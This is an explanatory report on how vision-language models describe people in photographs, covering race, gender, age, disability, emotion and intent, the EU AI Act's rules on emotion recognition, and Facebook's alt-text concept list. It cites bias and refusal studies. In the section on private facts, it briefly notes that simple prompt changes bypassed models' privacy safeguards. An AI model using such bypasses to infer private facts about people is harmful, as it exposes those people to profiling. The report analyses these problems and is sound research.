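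A model can also get a name from text in the picture. If someone uploads a scan of the local paper with "Ruth Amsel with her grandson Leo" printed under the platform photograph, the model can report the names in the caption without recognising anyone. Those names come from the newspaper, and a reader can judge how far to trust it. If they upload the photograph alone, any name has to come from the face, the setting or a guess.

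In tests of face recognition, it is easy to confuse recognizing a face with using other clues in the image. A politician may stand at a lectern with their name on it, and footballers often have their names on their shirts. In 2025, Llama 4 Scout was shown a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film and listed actors from an earlier film of that name, apparently working from the title and not the faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash named all four of the new actors correctly, although the poster was more recent than its training data.

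Under Anthropic's 2024 rules for Claude, if a user said who was in a picture, Claude could discuss that person but could not confirm that the face was theirs. According to Anthropic, Claude never receives an image file's metadata, so it can't read any names a press photographer may have recorded there.

Models also make mistakes when reading text in images. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) cites a test called REVAL, in which models struggled to recognise details such as home addresses, telephone numbers and credit card numbers. Misreading the name on a blurred badge could mislead a blind reader as badly as putting the wrong name to a face.

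### Race and gender when nobody has asked

A name identifies one person, while words for race and gender place that person in a group. The human captions in COCO and Flickr30K mentioned race more often for people who weren't white, and CLIP has a similar tendency. In *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), researchers compared each face with two texts, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". For a group $g$ they calculated

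$$m(g) = \frac{\text{number of images } i \text{ of group } g \text{ with } \cos(i, t_n) > \cos(i, t_m)}{\text{number of images of group } g}$$

where $t_n$ is the vector of the neutral text and $t_m$ that of the text with the group's name. The paper calls this share "markedness", although a high value means that the group usually goes unmarked. For white faces it was 51, 54 and 33 percent in three collections of photographs. It was generally lower for other groups, including Black and Asian people, so CLIP more often preferred the text that named their race. The researchers conclude that white is CLIP's default racial category.

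The default is not overwhelming, since CLIP still preferred "white person" for at least about half of the white faces. Part of the result may also come from web captions often using "white" to describe clothes, which could weaken the word's link with people. But captions use "black" that way too, so clothes can't easily explain the difference between white and Black faces. Marking in the captions explains it better. Later tuning can't be the cause, because the test used CLIP's image and text vectors directly.

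*VisBias* (2025) gives better evidence of what models write by themselves than a preference between two supplied texts does. Each model wrote 11,200 descriptions, 16 per image, which implies 700 images. The researchers looked for words that distinguished the descriptions of two gender groups and five racial groups. "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people. "Doctor" appeared mainly for men and "nurse" mainly for women. Gemini and Midjourney showed the strongest bias, mostly against Middle Eastern and Black people, as measured by the tone of the words and a list of racial stereotypes.

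A face doesn't show a person's religion, so calling someone Muslim requires other evidence, such as clothing or a place of worship. The word list can't show whether the models had such evidence. It also can't show how common the habit is, because a word can distinguish two groups even if it appears in only a few dozen descriptions. To measure marking in current models, researchers would have to count how often each model mentions race for each group when asked only for a description, as van Miltenburg did for human captions of babies.

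The source of these words is harder to establish than for CLIP. A model could have learned to associate "Muslim" with Middle Eastern faces from web captions, or from the text its language model was trained on before any image training.

### What models say when asked about race or gender

Models can often answer a direct question about someone's race or gender. OpenAI gave GPT-4V such questions with five possible answers and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. It later added refusals for most of these questions. Girrbach and colleagues told the models that labelled race in LAION-400M to choose a category only if there were clear visual cues. They kept a label only if it also matched the caption. For example, if a search for "India" had found the picture, they kept the label only if every model answered "South Asian".

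A model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested five models for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased model scored 98 on a measure where 0 would mean no bias. They concluded that a test needs several versions of each question because a single wording can mislead. Wording also mattered in the study by Marin-Llobet's team, where models that had written "person" chose "male" for most hairdressers when they were told to guess.

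A refusal can also depend on who is in the picture. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) generated ten images each of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. They wrote ten neutral prompts, paired each one with every image, and collected ten responses per pair from each of six models, for a total of 1,000 responses per group and model.

| Model | Share of responses that were refusals, lowest to highest group |
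|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 49–65% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35–51% |
| The other four, including GPT-4o mini | At most 2.2% |

Phi-3.5-Vision refused most often for Asian people, at 64.7 percent. A blind person using this model would get no answer more often about some colleagues than about others. With only ten images per group, a few unusual pictures could produce part of the 16-point gap between groups. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ten real photographs per group, and the gap remained. All six models are fairly old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

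The refusals must come from later tuning, for the same reason as GPT-4V's, but why they vary by group is less clear. The tuning examples might have paired refusals with some groups more than others. Or the developers might have trained the model to refuse whenever race seems relevant, and the model might have learned when that is from captions that mention race mainly for people who aren't white. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same refusal training to models trained on different captions.

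The other models had different problems. LLaVA-NeXT inferred the cultural background of people labelled Middle Eastern from their appearance, while other models described only clothes and setting. VISTA flags a model when its answers are unusually uniform and differ from the other models' answers, so it would miss any tendency that all six share. Marking could well be one, because many models are trained on overlapping sets of captions.

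### Age and disability

Age has received less attention than race or gender. Museum guides let describers use age terms without conditions, whereas OpenAI had GPT-4V refuse to state age. Neither approach settles how a model should describe a grey-haired person for whom "older" is a reasonable estimate but "in her seventies" is a guess.

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 realistic generated images, which showed people at work or in everyday activities. They then repeated the request nine times per image, each time adding that the person may have a certain kind of disability, such as one affecting hearing, mobility or mental health. Pairing each new description with the original gave 1,800 pairs per model. Another language model compared the descriptions in each pair and judged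 whether the new one contained interpretations that the image didn't support.

In the paper's example, the neutral description is of a person working at a computer in a calm, tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health disorders, the same person is described as "seemingly withdrawn and tense", in lighting that may reflect emotional strain.

| Model | Added unsupported interpretation | Withheld all or part of the description |
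|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% |
| Phi-4 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.2% |

The median across the 15 models was 40.9 percent. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsupported interpretation, but it also withheld descriptions most often. If someone mentions that a friend is deaf and asks what the friend is doing in a photograph, a withheld description may be no more useful to them than an invented mood.

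The experiment measures how a model responds when the user supplies the category, not what it says unprompted about a wheelchair or a white cane. The wording also invites interpretation, since a person asked to describe someone "considering they may have" a disorder might look for signs of it too. The judging model was given only the two texts, so it could not check either against the image.

Models could have learned these associations from captions or from any other text about disabled people. But the two OpenAI models differ by more than 40 percentage points, which suggests that the developer's choices matter a great deal. OpenAI doesn't say what captions each model learned from, so different training data could also explain the gap. Panda and colleagues also report that more specific prompts and preference tuning substantially reduced the unsupported interpretations. Developers can therefore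 change this behaviour without rewriting the captions, even if captions caused it.

### Private facts from ordinary photographs

Models can also assign people to groups using the rest of the picture. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) summarises research in which vision-language models inferred people's demographics, location, social and economic status and lifestyle from harmless-looking images. The clues may be in clothes or furniture, so hiding the face doesn't remove them.

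Several photographs can reveal more about a person than one can. Suppose that Ruth Amsel posts the platform picture, another in which she wears a hospital lanyard, and a third taken at her front door. A model might work out from these where she lives and what her job is, without recognising her. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduces a collection of thousands of annotated photographs for testing this kind of profiling, and a method that makes it more accurate.

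Developers' safeguards against this are uneven. In *MultiPriv*, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 45 percent of English requests about a person's finances but only 8 percent of those about location. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* cites an earlier study of social media images, which found that simple changes to a prompt could bypass the safeguards.

An inference of this kind may be correct and well supported, unlike the guess that a stranger is a grandmother. The harm is that someone learns it at all. Better captions of people would do little to prevent that, because a model that can read a street sign and recognise a uniform can already make the inference.

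## When do models read emotion and intent into a picture?

If a model infers someone's job from a lanyard, the employer could confirm it, but nobody keeps a record of people's feelings and intentions. A photograph can show that a woman is smiling but not that she is happy, or that a man is holding a knife but not that he is about to attack.

Intentions are somewhat easier to check than feelings because they concern what happens next. If a man holding a knife goes on to slice an onion, the guess that he was about to attack someone was probably wrong. But a photograph doesn't show what he does next, so a person or model describing it has to rely on the surroundings, such as a chopping board.

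### Inferring emotions from faces

Many people assume that others smile when happy, scowl when angry and so on, consistently enough that you can read the emotion from the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this the common view and reviews the evidence for it, focusing mainly on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

The common view that faces show emotion is true only if people usually make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity).

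The main figures on how reliably faces show emotion come from a meta-analysis that combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. The average correlation between the face and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. By the criteria Barrett and colleagues adopted, 20 to 40 percent is weak evidence of reliability, and strong evidence starts at 70 percent.

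Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the emotion. People who aren't happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to show real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

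Specificity matters because a describer has to reason backwards, from the face to the feeling. For anger, the calculation is

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the share of angry people who scowl, $f$ is the share of other people who scowl, and $b$ is the share of people in that setting who are angry. Barrett puts $r$ at about 25 percent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Suppose that one person in ten is angry. If only 1 percent of the others scowl, a scowling person is angry with a probability of 74 percent. If 10 percent of the others scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, the probability falls to 22 percent. So the same face can be good evidence of anger in one place and poor evidence in another.

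Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown. They think faces carry some meaning, since people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but that this meaning varies with the person, the culture and the situation. They also argue that products sold as emotion detectors detect only facial movements, and do so imperfectly. In a 2017 competition using everyday photographs, programs detected these movements with less than 83 percent accuracy, measured against expert human coders.

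### Stronger evidence from averages and context

Some psychologists think this conclusion understates the link between emotions and facial expressions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a strong effect. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), whose earlier work supplied the averages in Barrett's review, reported an average effect of 0.13 in studies that coded the whole facial expression. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that their analyses show a substantial association, as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It adds that the association would be even larger if they had not excluded some studies, such as those of amusement, from the main analysis.

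Both sides may be right, because an effect can be large for social psychology and still be too weak to judge one person by. A correlation of 0.31 means the face accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the measured emotion.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that faces are informative. The study collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions. Human raters and software judged the recorded faces, and the study used these judgements to predict the average feelings each video produced.

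With one person's recording per video, the predictions correlated with the reported feelings at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging the faces of everyone who had watched the same video raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80. Averaging cancels out individual differences, but a caption is usually based on one photograph of one face, so the lower figures are more relevant.

Even the lower figures should be treated with caution, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, which people in ordinary photographs may not do. On the other hand, the models had to predict what viewers in general felt, and a person's face may reveal more about their own feelings than about other people's. Some of the researchers also worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

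Other research finds wide agreement about what faces mean. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it studied. This agreement supports a caption such as "she looks happy", which describes an impression many onlookers would share. It gives weaker support to "she is happy", because onlookers can agree and still be wrong. Some expressions are also interpreted differently across cultures. According to Barrett and colleagues, Americans associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, while Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat.

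Context changes how people judge emotion in a photograph. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers inferred different emotions when they were given the scenario with the photograph than when they saw the photograph alone. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* reports that some emotions, such as jealousy and regret, seem to have no distinctive facial expression, so a caption that calls someone jealous must draw on something else, such as who is dancing with whom.

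### Datasets that ask for more than the visible

Crowdworkers captioning COCO and Flickr30K were told not to speculate, though some still invented a "stern lecture" or a family relationship. In *Face2Text* (2018), by contrast, Gatt, Tanti and colleagues say a good description of a face covers physical features, emotions and things that aren't directly visible. They had 185 volunteers write 1,400 descriptions of 400 close-up photographs of public figures. The instructions banned names and limited descriptions to 500 characters, but left the content open. Volunteers got sample descriptions of four faces as a guide.

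One volunteer described a serious-looking man as "a middle eastern gentleman struggling with an administrative problem", and another wrote only "criminal". A third listed his receding hairline, groomed moustache and double chin, then added that he had an unhappy face.

Gatt's team found physical attributes in 85 percent of the descriptions, inferred elements in 46 percent and emotional states in 44 percent. To test how well they agreed, nine members of the team judged the same 20 descriptions. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.87 for whether a description mentioned emotion but only 0.48 for whether it contained an inference. Some members counted age and nationality as inferred, while others counted them as physical.

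Twenty descriptions are too few for a precise figure, but the disagreement points to a problem with telling a model "do not infer". If people who built a corpus together disagree about what counts as inference, a model could follow that instruction and still state people's ages. Gatt and colleagues raise the same problem for emotion when they ask whether a smiling person qualifies as happy.

Researchers have also built datasets about motives. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition*, survey several of them.

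| Dataset | Material | What the labels or answers cover |
|---|---|---|
| Intentonomy | 14,455 images | 28 intentions that people perceive in the images, in groups such as "virtue" |
| IntentQA | 4,303 videos with 16,297 questions | Why and how people act, what they did before and what they do next |
| MC-EIU | 56,012 utterances from seven television series | Seven emotions and nine intentions |

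IntentQA includes questions about the past and the future, which COCO's fourth rule barred crowdworkers from describing. The difference is partly justified because IntentQA uses videos, which may show what happened before and after an action. Intentonomy has only still images, so its labels record what onlookers think someone intends.

The television scenes in MC-EIU show actors performing feelings so that an audience will recognise them. A model trained on these scenes may treat a stranger's expression in everyday life as an equally clear sign of what that person feels.

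### Guesses in answers and guesses in descriptions

Training uses the same next-word loss whether or not the text contains guesses. Datasets differ in the text the model has to predict and in whether the input includes a request for a guess. For a photograph of a man with a knife, the target might be "A man holds a knife over a chopping board" if captioners were told not to speculate. In a dataset of questions about motives, the input could include "Why is the man holding a knife?", with "To prepare dinner" as the target.

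A model can learn to answer questions about motives while leaving them out of its default descriptions, because the question tells it which kind of text to produce. Face2Text gives no such signal, because the inferences are part of the descriptions. If a tenth of a model's examples of describing faces came from Face2Text and the rest contained no inferences, a model that fitted this mixture perfectly would add an inference to about 5 percent of its descriptions of similar faces without being asked.

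Training on questions about motives can also teach a model to supply the most likely motive, however weak the evidence. This happens when every answer in the dataset gives a motive, because the model then gets no examples of replying that the picture doesn't show why someone is doing something.

### Three levels of inference

A prompt can also control how much a model infers. *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) defines a scale from 1 to 5 and uses three of its levels.

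| Level | What the prompt asks for | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Movements of the face or body, without adjectives, emotions or interpretation | "The woman had raised eyebrows and pursed lips." |
| 3 | Features that hint at an emotion, and what they indicate | "The woman raised her eyebrows in disapproval and pursed her lips angrily." |
| 5 | A decision about which of six emotions the person feels | "The woman was furious, with angry eyes and pursed mouth." |

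The researchers tested the levels on more than 9,000 clips from English and Chinese television series, each under four seconds long. InternVL2-26B, a vision-language model, described the speaker at each level. GPT-4o mini, a language model without access to the clip, then used the description to choose the speaker's emotion.

Level 1 descriptions worked so poorly that the researchers left them out of their final method. That method combined predictions from the other two levels and from the transcript of the conversation. It scored 0.523 for English and 0.592 for Chinese, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The transcript alone scored 0.498 and 0.568, so adding the descriptions improved the scores only slightly.

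The failure of Level 1 suggests that a strictly literal description can lose information that a more interpretive one keeps. But the prompt was unusually strict. It banned all adjectives, even "wide" for eyes. The reader was also a language model, GPT-4o mini, and a person might infer more from pursed lips.

A separate task, also called VIBE, tests whether models interpret visible cues correctly. It has 994 questions about 433 clips. Each question gives a cue that human annotators have confirmed, such as a smile, and offers two interpretations. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while a woman in a hospital gown pats his leg. InternVL2-26B identified the smile but interpreted it as a sign of joy.

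The best model, GPT-4o mini, answered 75.3 percent of the questions correctly. Two people who each answered 100 questions scored 92.5 percent. The gap is more serious than it appears from these totals. Each question started from an interpretation that InternVL2-26B had written. Annotators judged whether it was correct, and the researchers then added a wrong alternative to a correct interpretation or a correct alternative to a wrong one. The table separates these two cases, each of which includes two types of question.

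| Who answered | Original interpretation was correct | Original interpretation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90–95% | 17–31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90–94% | 23–25% |
| InternVL2-8B | 94–97% | 6–13% |
| Humans | 95% | 82–89% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in both columns. When the original interpretation was wrong, the models usually chose it anyway. The published scores imply that it was wrong for about a quarter of the questions, so a program that always accepted it would score about 75 percent, the same as the best model. The models probably chose the original so often because it tends to be the conventional interpretation, such as joy for a smile, and they defaulted to that whatever else was in the clip.

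These models are small or old by current standards, and the researchers chose clips whose emotion had been misjudged in earlier tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would misread an ordinary photograph. The human score also needs qualification, because the questions include only cases where at least two annotators agreed. Annotators agreed 74.5 percent of the time on whether a cue was present (chance was 50 percent) and 52.8 percent of the time on whether an interpretation was correct (chance was 33 percent). Adjusted for chance in the same way as kappa, agreement was about 0.5 on the cue's presence and 0.3 on its interpretation.

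A rule against inference would not have prevented all of the models' mistakes, because a model can describe a smile that isn't there without inferring anything from it. Annotators found that 27.3 percent of the cues in the model's descriptions were not in the clip, and that the model had misinterpreted 27.5 percent of the cues that were.

### Beliefs, motives and the people they are attributed to

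Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,095 questions about what people in photographs think, feel or intend. The photographs show rituals, clothing and social occasions from many cultures. They tested ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and the best scored 93.88 percent.

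The models were weaker on questions about false beliefs, where someone in the scene thinks something that isn't true, with scores from 19 to 83 percent. Al Nazi and colleagues also suspect that the models got their high scores partly by favouring positive, socially constructive answers over negative ones, without relying much on the picture. A model with that tendency would do well on photographs of weddings and festivals, but might describe a tense family meal as a happy gathering. The same paper mentions a 2025 test by Wen and others with 30 scenes, in which advanced models struggled to infer intentions when people were deceiving each other or had hidden motives.

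Models could also attribute different feelings to different groups. One reason to suspect this is that the tone of captions in LAION-400M differs by perceived race and gender. But VIBE reports results by emotion and type of cue, and Al Nazi and colleagues report theirs by task, difficulty and image source, so neither set of results shows whether a model finds anger or threat more often in people of a particular perceived race or gender. A direct test would change the person but keep the expression and scene the same, then compare how often the descriptions mention anger or danger.

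The webcam study shows how errors could differ between cultures. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American reactions and applied it to Japanese ones, or the reverse, its predictions became less accurate, mostly because expressions of joy, disgust and some other emotions were much milder in Japan. Adjusting for this difference made the predictions much more accurate. A captioning model trained mainly on American faces could make the same mistake and describe a quietly delighted Japanese person as expressionless.

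### When a plain description misleads

A describer who leaves out feelings because they can't be known can still lead readers to a false inference about them. For example, "A man is smiling" is an accurate description of a man smiling through tears beside a hospital patient, but most readers would assume from it that he is happy. A sighted person who saw his tears would probably avoid that mistake.

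Some of the blind readers in Stangl's interviews asked for information about emotion and intent. The mood may be the main reason someone shared a family photograph. A description that lists five people, a table and a cake, but doesn't mention that everyone is laughing at the grandfather, could leave out that reason.

Describers can often convey a mood without naming a feeling by adding visible details, as in "A man smiles with tears in his eyes while a woman in a hospital gown pats his leg." Readers can then draw their own conclusions. The setting can also convey the mood. A describer who writes "People in black stand around a coffin" doesn't have to mention grief, which some of the mourners may not feel.

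This approach takes more words, which matters in an alt text of fifteen. It also assumes that readers know what facial movements usually mean, and someone who has never seen a face may get little from "raised eyebrows and pursed lips". For that reader, "she looks annoyed" may be more accessible. The word "looks" presents the annoyance as an impression, although VIBE's annotators disagreed often enough to show that another onlooker might have a different one.

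How much an error matters depends on how the reader will use the description. Describing a bored person in a holiday picture as cheerful does little harm. But if a model's description leads a security guard to believe that a caterer holding a knife is about to attack, the caterer could get hurt. Inferring intentions therefore calls for more caution than inferring moods. "A man in an apron is holding a knife" would also give the guard better information.

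### The European Union's limits on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes detecting a smile from inferring happiness. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about their faces or voices. An explanatory passage, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX (2024) reproduces, excludes the detection of an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile or a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The passage also doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions.

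The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition systems only in workplaces and educational institutions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The official reasoning, also on DATUREX's site, is that employers and schools have power over people and could treat them unfavourably because of an intrusive system's output. Systems for medical or safety purposes are exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the workplace ban also covers recruitment and probation periods, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

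Outside those settings, the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk rules have not taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment, came into force on July 27, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists some new prohibitions and later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes. The new deadline for standalone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

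Most ordinary image description appears to fall outside the ban. "A person is smiling" reports an obvious expression, and "people in black stand around a coffin" describes a scene. "She looks worried" is closer to the definition if the model bases it on her face. Even then, a general description app is not obviously a system for inferring emotions, and someone using it on holiday photographs at home is not in a workplace or a school. But an employer who used the same model to rate applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in interview videos would be doing what the Act forbids.

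A blind employee who uses a description app in a meeting is a harder case. Sighted colleagues can see the manager frowning, and the app may report the frown. If the employee asks whether the manager seems annoyed, the answer is an inference about emotion at work. The worry about employers' power hardly applies when an employee asks about a manager. But the exemption mentions only medical and safety reasons, and it is unclear whether accessibility counts as either.

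## How could a developer specify what a model should say about people?

The European Union's AI Act forbids very few ordinary descriptions, so a developer still has to decide whether a model should write "woman", "smiling" or "in a wheelchair" about a stranger. Facebook had to make this decision in 2016, when it launched automatic alt text, a feature that describes users' photographs to blind people. Facebook did not publish its rules, but *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* reconstructs them from the company's research paper and blog posts, and from press reports.

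### How Facebook chose 97 concepts

Facebook's system chose tags from a fixed list and put them after the words "Image may contain" instead of writing sentences. To draw up the list, Facebook had 30 people look through 200,000 random photographs and pick three to ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts as candidates and removed 103, leaving 97.

Facebook removed words such as "woman" and "boy" from its list because, it said, gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent than what may appear visually on photos". It removed "young" and "happy" because they are vague and depend on context, and "landmark" because it would be hard for an algorithm to learn. It kept "smiling", "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry". Facebook thus separated smiling from happiness years before the AI Act did. It presumably kept "baby" but not "young" because people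 agree much more on who is a baby than on who is young. "Beard" and "jewelry" describe visible things, but they can also suggest a person's gender, which the list leaves out.

Facebook also set the system to show a tag only if the model was at least about 80 percent confident in it, or 98 percent for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative said that tags involving race would need much higher confidence than usual.

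If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, tags with a score of 98 percent are right 98 percent of the time, so at most 2 percent of the sensitive tags that users hear should be wrong. But Facebook's users uploaded about 350 million images a day, so a sensitive tag that appeared on 1 percent of them could still be wrong up to 70,000 times a day. A threshold can also introduce marking. If the model reaches 98 percent confidence more often for Black people than for white people, it will mention race more often for Black people, even if every tag is correct.

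Many of the blind participants in Facebook's research asked for the names of people in photos. In 2017 the company said it would not use face recognition for this until it had assessed the privacy risks. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at Facebook, found this frustrating. He said that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, he should be able to know that too. Facebook later offered face recognition to users who opted in, and by January 2021 its alt text could name them. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced it was shutting down the system, which also removed the names from alt text.

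Press coverage of the feature was mostly favourable, but Chancey Fleet, an accessibility scholar, called it "famously useless in the blind community". The artist Lior Zalmanson showed how it described famous photographs. President Kennedy's drive through Dallas, moments before his assassination, became "Ten people, car". Better technology would have produced more words, but Facebook would still have had to decide which ones to allow. By 2021 it had expanded the list to 1,200 concepts, but it did not say whether its rules on gender and race had changed.

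### Accuracy, social categories and relevance

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* separates three kinds of uncertainty about describing a person. The first is accuracy, meaning whether the model classifies the picture correctly according to its labels. The second comes from social categories themselves, since race, gender and disability have no fixed boundaries and much of what they involve is invisible. The third is relevance, which depends on what the picture is about and on the relationships among the reader, the person shown and the person who posted it.

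Facebook's 98 percent threshold deals only with accuracy. A model's 98 percent confidence in "woman" estimates how likely annotators would be to choose that label, not how likely the person is to be a woman.

The researchers use the tag "wheelchair" to show that the problems are separate. A model can probably recognise most wheelchairs, and people largely agree on what counts as one, so the tag raises little doubt about accuracy or categories. But whether a description should mention a wheelchair depends on the picture. Leaving it out would be absurd if the picture showed a wheelchair race. At an office party, "Five people, wheelchair, cake" would single out one guest for no good reason.

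Facebook's method could not make that distinction. Its annotators judged what was prominent in individual photographs, but the company turned their answers into a single list that it applied to every photograph. A current vision-language model can take the surrounding text and the reader's question into account, so a developer can now write rules about relevance.

### Leaving sensitive categories out

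The simplest rule is a list of words that the model may not use. This works well for tags, because a program can drop the banned ones. It is harder to apply to sentences. If a model has written "A woman kisses her husband", removing the gendered words leaves a broken sentence, and replacing them to get "A person kisses their spouse" keeps the guess that the two are married. The developer has to train the model to write differently or have a second program rewrite the result.

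Google applied such a rule in 2020, when its image-labelling service, Cloud Vision, began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google's reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". In April 2021, Amazon's face-analysis service still labelled faces male or female, and Microsoft's captions seemed to give gender in some cases but not in others.

Leaving out details about people is paternalistic towards blind readers if it removes every clue that sighted people get. Facebook defended its omissions by saying that "in some cases, no data is better than bad data". A blind user who relies on a wrong tag may say something offensive about a friend's picture, and the friend may also learn that Facebook has publicly labelled them. This is a good reason not to guess someone's race or gender, but a poor one for leaving out their hair or skin colour. A list of banned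 words therefore works better for facts that a photograph hardly ever supports, such as religion or sexual orientation, than for everything that might be sensitive.

### Describing only what is visible

A model can replace a category with the visible details an onlooker would use to assign it, rather than just leaving the category out. For example, "a woman" becomes "a person with long hair and a red dress". Nearly all the screen reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred this when the describer didn't know how someone identified. Oh and colleagues included a similar rule in the prompt for most of their 490 million captions.

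*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* offers an argument based on autonomy for leaving labels such as "woman" out of descriptions. The person in the picture can still choose their own terms, and readers can draw their own conclusions or none. A reader's conclusion also stays private, whereas if Facebook writes "woman", the person described may see the label and know that others have read it.

But the developer still controls what readers can conclude. Sighted people judge gender from many small cues, including some they couldn't name, while a description gives two or three obvious ones. A reader who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may give the nail polish far more weight than a sighted person would.

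The researchers also question whether "visible features" are as neutral as they sound. People in a very homogeneous society might not need words for skin tone, eye shape or nose size. We notice these features because societies have used them to sort people into groups. A developer who asks for skin tone but not earlobe shape is already relying on racial categories, even if the model never names a race.

 

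Descriptions can still include skin tone. It affects how people treat each other in the societies readers live in, which is why some readers ask about it. But a developer has to defend the choice of features by their use to readers, and can't simply call them objective. The same argument is a reason to prefer a fixed list to a general instruction. A model that has to give skin tone, hair, clothing and any mobility aid for every main figure can't mention skin only when it is dark, as it could if told to describe "visible features". However, the fixed list makes descriptions longer and more repetitive, and it draws attention to skin even in pictures where nobody would remark on it.

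### Using categories when there is evidence

A developer could also let the model use identity language under certain conditions, as museums do. Museum staff can look up a sitter's identity or ask about it, but a model needs that information in its input, for example in a caption, in an article around the picture or in what the user has said about the picture.

A social network could also recognise a person's face, find their profile and use the gender they entered there. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* raises this possibility but points out that people would have to accept face recognition to avoid a wrong description, and they may want neither. Blind users might feel that they were forcing this choice on their friends. The method also wouldn't work for most strangers in most pictures, because there is no profile to find.

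Text that accompanies the picture avoids the drawback, because using it doesn't require scanning a face. It also fits OpenAI's approach to testing GPT-4V, which defined an ungrounded inference as one that the information from the user does not justify. If a user uploads an article in which a man calls himself Deaf, a model can repeat that without guessing. When the text gives no such information, the model can use appearance language instead.

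If a rule lets a model mention a category when it is verified *or* relevant, relevance alone permits a guess. Race may be central to a photograph of a civil rights march, but that doesn't establish a particular marcher's race. Requiring both conditions prevents such guesses, although judging relevance may still bring back marking, as it can with human describers. A confidence threshold can't replace verification, because it doesn't check the model's guess against what the person has said.

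### Letting the reader ask for more

Readers want different amounts of detail, so a model could give a short description and answer questions about the rest. Cooper Hewitt similarly uses short and long texts. In 2021 Facebook let users expand a photograph's alt text, after learning that they wanted more detail about pictures from friends and family than about other pictures.

A model still needs a good default, because some users leave the choice of details to it. When OpenAI sampled prompts from GPT-4V's early users in July and August 2023, 20 percent asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

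A more serious difficulty is that a reader's question adds no evidence to the photograph. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models that had avoided mentioning gender called most hairdressers male when the prompt insisted on an answer. The developer therefore has to keep the standard of evidence the same while letting readers control how much the model describes. If a reader asks about a stranger's race, the model could describe the person's skin tone and explain that nothing in the picture or the text states their race.

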